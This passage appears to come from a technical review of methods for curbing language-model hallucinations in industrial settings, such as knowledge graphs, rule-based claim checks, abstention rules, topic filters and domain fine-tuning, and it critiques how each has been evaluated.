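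Some of the new links could cause transfers. Suppose a chunk contains the sentence "Coke ovens emit mainly aromatics, while sinter plants emit mainly alkanes." The chunk is linked to both processes and both groups of compounds, so there are four paths from a process to a group. Two are wrong, including the one from sintering to aromatics. A model that reads the sentence can tell which paths are right, but a program that only follows links can't. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the rebuild made some relations less specific.

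The rule for entities that appear together is riskier because it stores a guess as a direct link between them. It applies only to entities that would otherwise be isolated, and these have the least other evidence to correct a mistake.

The graph also contains 3,656 process nodes, far more than there are distinct processes in a steelworks. Many are probably variants of the same process, so a query about "iron-ore sintering" could miss a fact stored under another name. An evaluator can check both problems by sampling 100 links between sintering and a compound, opening the source text for each, and counting how many the text supports. The evaluator needs to count stated and inferred links separately.

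### Results with and without a graph

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, compared two ways of answering 139 maintenance questions, mostly about cooling equipment in a data centre. GPT-4 passed 65 percent when it worked from ordinary files and 82 percent when it only had to write a query and graph software did the counting and matching.

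The graph may account for only part of the 17-point difference. The 65 percent comes from the benchmark's published results and was scored differently from the 83 percent. On the benchmark's own rubric, GPT-4.1 scored 0.708 with the graph and 0.65 without it, though the two scores came from different judges. The prompt also had a large effect. With a basic prompt, the graph version passed only 55 percent, fewer than the version with files. Worked examples, correct property names and a second attempt after failed queries raised this to 83 percent, but the researchers made these improvements using the same 139 questions they tested on. Their company also develops the graph database.

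Another version passed 99 percent without a language model. It relied on rules the researchers had written for these types of question, and 53 of its 139 answers did not use the graph.

When the graph had nothing on a type of equipment, a language model added the missing facts, with a label showing where they came from. A model judge accepted 72 of 88 answers based on these facts. The label is essential, and answers need to display it to protect users, because without it an invented cause would later look like a retrieved fact.

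### The comparison Chat-ISV lacks

None of Su and colleagues' tests isolates what the graph contributes. To find out, an evaluator would run one base model in three versions:

| Version | Source of evidence | What a gain over the previous row would show |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | None | – |
| Plain retrieval | The 382 papers, searched by meaning | The value of having the papers |
| Graph | The same papers, searched through the graph | The value of organising them as a graph |

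Chat-ISV already contains the second version, because its middle tier is a plain search of the papers. The evaluator only has to switch off the other two tiers. Wikipedia should be off in every version, and the instructions and the amount of retrieved text should be as similar as possible across versions. Experts would then score all the answers blind and in random order.

The 100 existing questions are enough to detect only a fairly large difference. Paired questions about sintering and coking would be a good addition, because a graph's clearest advantage over plain search is in keeping processes apart. If the second and third versions did equally well on the paired questions, building the graph would be hard to justify. Testing a fourth version without the inferred links would show whether those links improve the answers or cause transfers between processes.

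*Beyond Vector Similarity* (2026) describes a useful preliminary test. It runs a graph search and an ordinary search by meaning on the same industrial data, and presents both sets of results in fixed templates so that no language model affects them. The test shows which search finds more, but not which one leads a model to give more accurate answers.

### Rules that check a claim

The simplest rule is a unit check. It would reject an emission factor in kilowatts, but not Chat-ISV's 0.9973 grams of chloromethane per tonne, because grams per tonne is a valid unit for an emission factor. To catch that error, the program would have to compare both the number and the unit with the source.

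A physical bound rejects values outside a possible range. Suppose that the rule converts every sinter-plant figure to a concentration, assumes 2,000 cubic metres of gas per tonne, and rejects anything above 120 milligrams per cubic metre, roughly the highest reported value for non-methane VOCs. If a model writes kilograms instead of grams and claims 11.14 kilograms of non-methane hydrocarbons per tonne, the concentration is:

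11,140 grams × 1,000 ÷ 2,000 = 5,570 milligrams per cubic metre

The rule rejects this claim. But if the model says that a working plant emits 11.14 grams per tonne, the result is 5.57 milligrams per cubic metre, and the rule accepts the claim. The claim is still unsupported, because the figure of 11.14 grams per tonne comes from a laboratory sinter cup.

A tighter limit would catch more errors but also reject more true values. Even a limit of 120 milligrams per cubic metre may be too low. Wang, Liu and colleagues measured 378.27 grams of total VOCs per tonne with coal, which would come to 189 milligrams per cubic metre at the same gas flow.

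In a mass balance, no more of an element can leave a process than entered it. If the ingredients for a tonne of sinter contained 50 grams of chlorine (a made-up figure), the exhaust couldn't carry away 80 grams. A claim of 40 grams would pass this check, even if no one had measured it.

Claims about causes need a different kind of rule, such as a list of possible causes in the process. For chlorine in sinter gas, the list might contain the ore, the coke, recycled residues and added calcium chloride. This would block the PVC explanation, but it would still allow an answer that attributes the chlorine to calcium chloride at a plant that adds none. It would also reject a true but unusual cause missing from the list.

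### Tests of rule checks

*Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes a system that assesses whether a new power plant or large consumer can connect to an electricity grid. During development, DeepSeek-R1 stated that one point on a test grid could take about 127 megawatts, but the verified limit was 3.9 megawatts. The model had not run the simulation that would have shown the correct limit.

Grid-Mind now sends such questions straight to the simulation. Software also adds a warning to any reply that contains figures if no relevant calculation has been run. It doesn't check whether each figure came from a calculation, so once a relevant calculation has been run, an invented number can appear next to a calculated one without a warning.

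Shamseldein tested two models on eight capacity questions each, with and without these two checks. Neither model invented a figure in either condition, because both ran the simulation without being forced to. Both conditions included an instruction not to invent figures, which may have been enough to stop them. The test therefore provides no evidence that the checks reduce errors. With no errors in eight questions, the true error rate could still be as high as 31 percent. With the checks, DeepSeek-R1's average response time fell from 94 to 28 seconds.

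*Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for chip factories. The language model suggests processing steps, and a checker rules out any that the equipment can't perform or that fall outside the approved settings.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification for Preventing LLM Hallucinations in Process Control* (Galitsky and Rybalov, 2026) checks causes with logic instead of a fixed list. Its software tests whether a model's explanation of a fault fits the evidence, then generates rival explanations to see whether any defeats it. On 500 scenarios, the paper reports a substantial reduction in false explanations, especially plausible-sounding ones that contradicted the plant's records. This approach suits invented causes better than a list does, because it can reject a cause that is possible in general but did not produce this fault. However, it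 needs evidence from the plant, which a general question about sintering does not include.

### Treating a symptom as a search cue

A less strict way to discourage invented causes is to avoid storing causes as settled facts. In *little m*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) took this approach with a system that turns a description of an industrial process into equations for controlling it. Each of the 55 entries in its library starts from a symptom. In one, the concentration of an evaporator's product keeps swinging after the feed changes. That entry lists possible control methods, the conditions for using each one and the measurements an engineer would need. The system uses the symptom only to find the entry, not as proof of a cause.

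The entry also tells the model to leave missing limits and timings unresolved. In a worked example about a mixing tank, the system kept the unknown volume as a symbol instead of making up a number.

None of this is enforced, because the library is only guidance in the prompt and no program checks the equations against physical laws. A later prompt calls for a "root cause analysis" of each problem, and a model given only a symptom could easily invent a cause.

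In the main comparison, experts preferred little m's overall result in 66 percent of their votes, ahead of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. But little m runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the better base model may explain the preference. The researchers' test of the same system without its library is more informative:

| Similarity to the reference solution | With library | Without library |
|---|---|---|
| Decision variables | 0.733 | 0.720 |
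| Objective | 0.518 | 0.510 |
| Constraints | 0.418 | 0.381 |

The library helped most with constraints, the equations and limits that a solution must satisfy. Without the library, little m's constraint score was slightly below those of both comparison systems. The gains are small given that the test had only 50 textbook problems, and the scores measure how closely the equations match a reference, not whether the system identifies the right cause.

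The Finnish research centre VTT gives a broader set of examples in *Large Language Model hallucination mitigation in three industrial use cases* (2026), which presents three projects and a move from online to offline models. Its stated aim is to demonstrate how established safeguards fit into industrial systems. This is useful to someone designing such a system, but it isn't evidence of how many errors the safeguards prevent. A company that moves from an online model to an offline one should repeat its tests, because it has changed the model as well as the safeguards.

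### The cost of required abstention

A constraint can require a system to decline whenever it finds no source, or to ask for missing details before it answers. This should stop many guesses at emission factors. It won't stop the system from treating a passage it found about coking as evidence about sintering. The system may also respond to the requirement with a generic summary that is easy to support.

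Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong. A new rule makes it decline 40 of the questions, including 22 it would have got wrong and 18 it would have got right, which leaves 52 correct answers and 8 false ones. Declining 40 questions at random would have removed 12 false answers on average, so the rule does better than chance. Whether the rule is worth using depends on how heavily false answers are penalised. At one point per correct answer, the score falls from 70 to 52 if false answers carry no penalty, but rises from −20 to 28 if each one loses 3 points.

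Grid-Mind shows both a benefit and a drawback of domain constraints. When a request lacked a necessary detail, such as the location, the system originally handled only 2 of 15 cases correctly. After Shamseldein added a rule requiring it to ask for missing details, it handled all 15. But it mishandled 5 of 16 complete requests, mostly because it asked for more information than it needed. In a small trial with GPT-4o as the base model, the system kept asking for confirmation and finished none of eight complete requests.

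When a model lacks information, asking for it can preserve much of the usefulness that would be lost by declining to answer. When Ye and colleagues removed information from their problems, little m's score for constraints fell to 0.314. Letting it ask questions raised the score to 0.423, about the same as with the full description. However, a simulated user supplied a missing fact whenever a question was relevant to it, and a real operator might not be able to do that.

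Some systems decline questions based on their subject. In *Knowledge Enhanced Industrial Question-Answering Using Large Language Models*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2025) put a filter in front of ChatGLM2-6B, a small and now very old model. The filter rejects questions that aren't about industry and sorts the rest into five sectors, each with its own document library.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
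| Model alone | 50.52% |
| With the filter | 66.06% |
| With the filter and retrieval | 73.92% |

The accuracy gain in the middle row is puzzling because a filter gives the model no new knowledge. Rejected questions may have been left out of the score. If the model had answered 505 of 1,000 questions correctly and the filter had removed 235 of the other 495, accuracy would have risen from 50.5 to 66 percent with no new correct answers. Evaluators should report how many questions the filter rejected.

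The filter also misclassifies questions from related sectors. In a test with 200 questions per category, it labelled 11 petroleum questions as chemical and 8 chemical questions as petroleum, which would send them to the wrong library. It can't prevent a transfer from coking to sintering if both processes belong to the metallurgy library.

### Further training on domain text

A developer can also continue a model's training on papers and manuals from the field. *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* cites earlier work in which this training sharply improved a model's reliability on chip-design tasks, including engineering questions. But Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that teaching a model new facts can make it forget old ones, and later experiments have clarified when this happens.

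Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained small open models on 8,000 facts the models could already recall and 8,000 they could not. They then tested the models on other facts the models could recall before this training. Accuracy on these peaked at 93 percent, then fell by about 15 points as the models learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training included only facts the models could already recall.

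Their remedy, self-distillation, penalises the model for drifting from the answers of an earlier copy of itself:

total loss = error on the training examples + λ × difference from the earlier copy's outputs

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, accuracy on the old facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without it. Another method, which updated only some of the model's weights, preserved accuracy on the old facts equally well but taught the model almost none of the new ones. That method would suit a company that wants answers in a certain format, but not one that wants to add emission figures.

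In one experiment, learning invented facts reduced a model's accuracy on real ones much more when the invented names looked realistic. The researchers taught the model the countries of 10,000 invented places. Its accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points when the invented names, such as "Bergadena", resembled those of real cities, and by 2.1 points when they were random codes. With a million invented places, the drop was 39 points for realistic names and no more than 4 for codes.

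In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism that resembles overshadowing. They trained models on facts about invented people, such as their university and year of birth. Learning new facts made a model attend less to the person's name in a question and rely more on the surrounding words. The errors were worst when every example of one kind of fact was new, and they spread to questions with similar wording. Adding a small amount of familiar material near the end of training restored attention to the name and substantially reduced the errors.

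If the same happens with industrial processes, training a model on new facts about sintering could damage what it knows about coking, because questions about the two use much of the same wording. Emission figures are a particular concern because almost all of them may be new to the model. This is still a prediction, since neither study tested industrial facts and both used fairly small models.

To test whether training a model on company documents reduces its errors, an evaluator can ask the paired questions before and after training, along with questions about related processes that the model originally got right. The evaluator should also give the original model the same documents through retrieval. If retrieval works equally well, it is the better choice, because an engineer can open the source of a figure and the company can correct a document without retraining the model.
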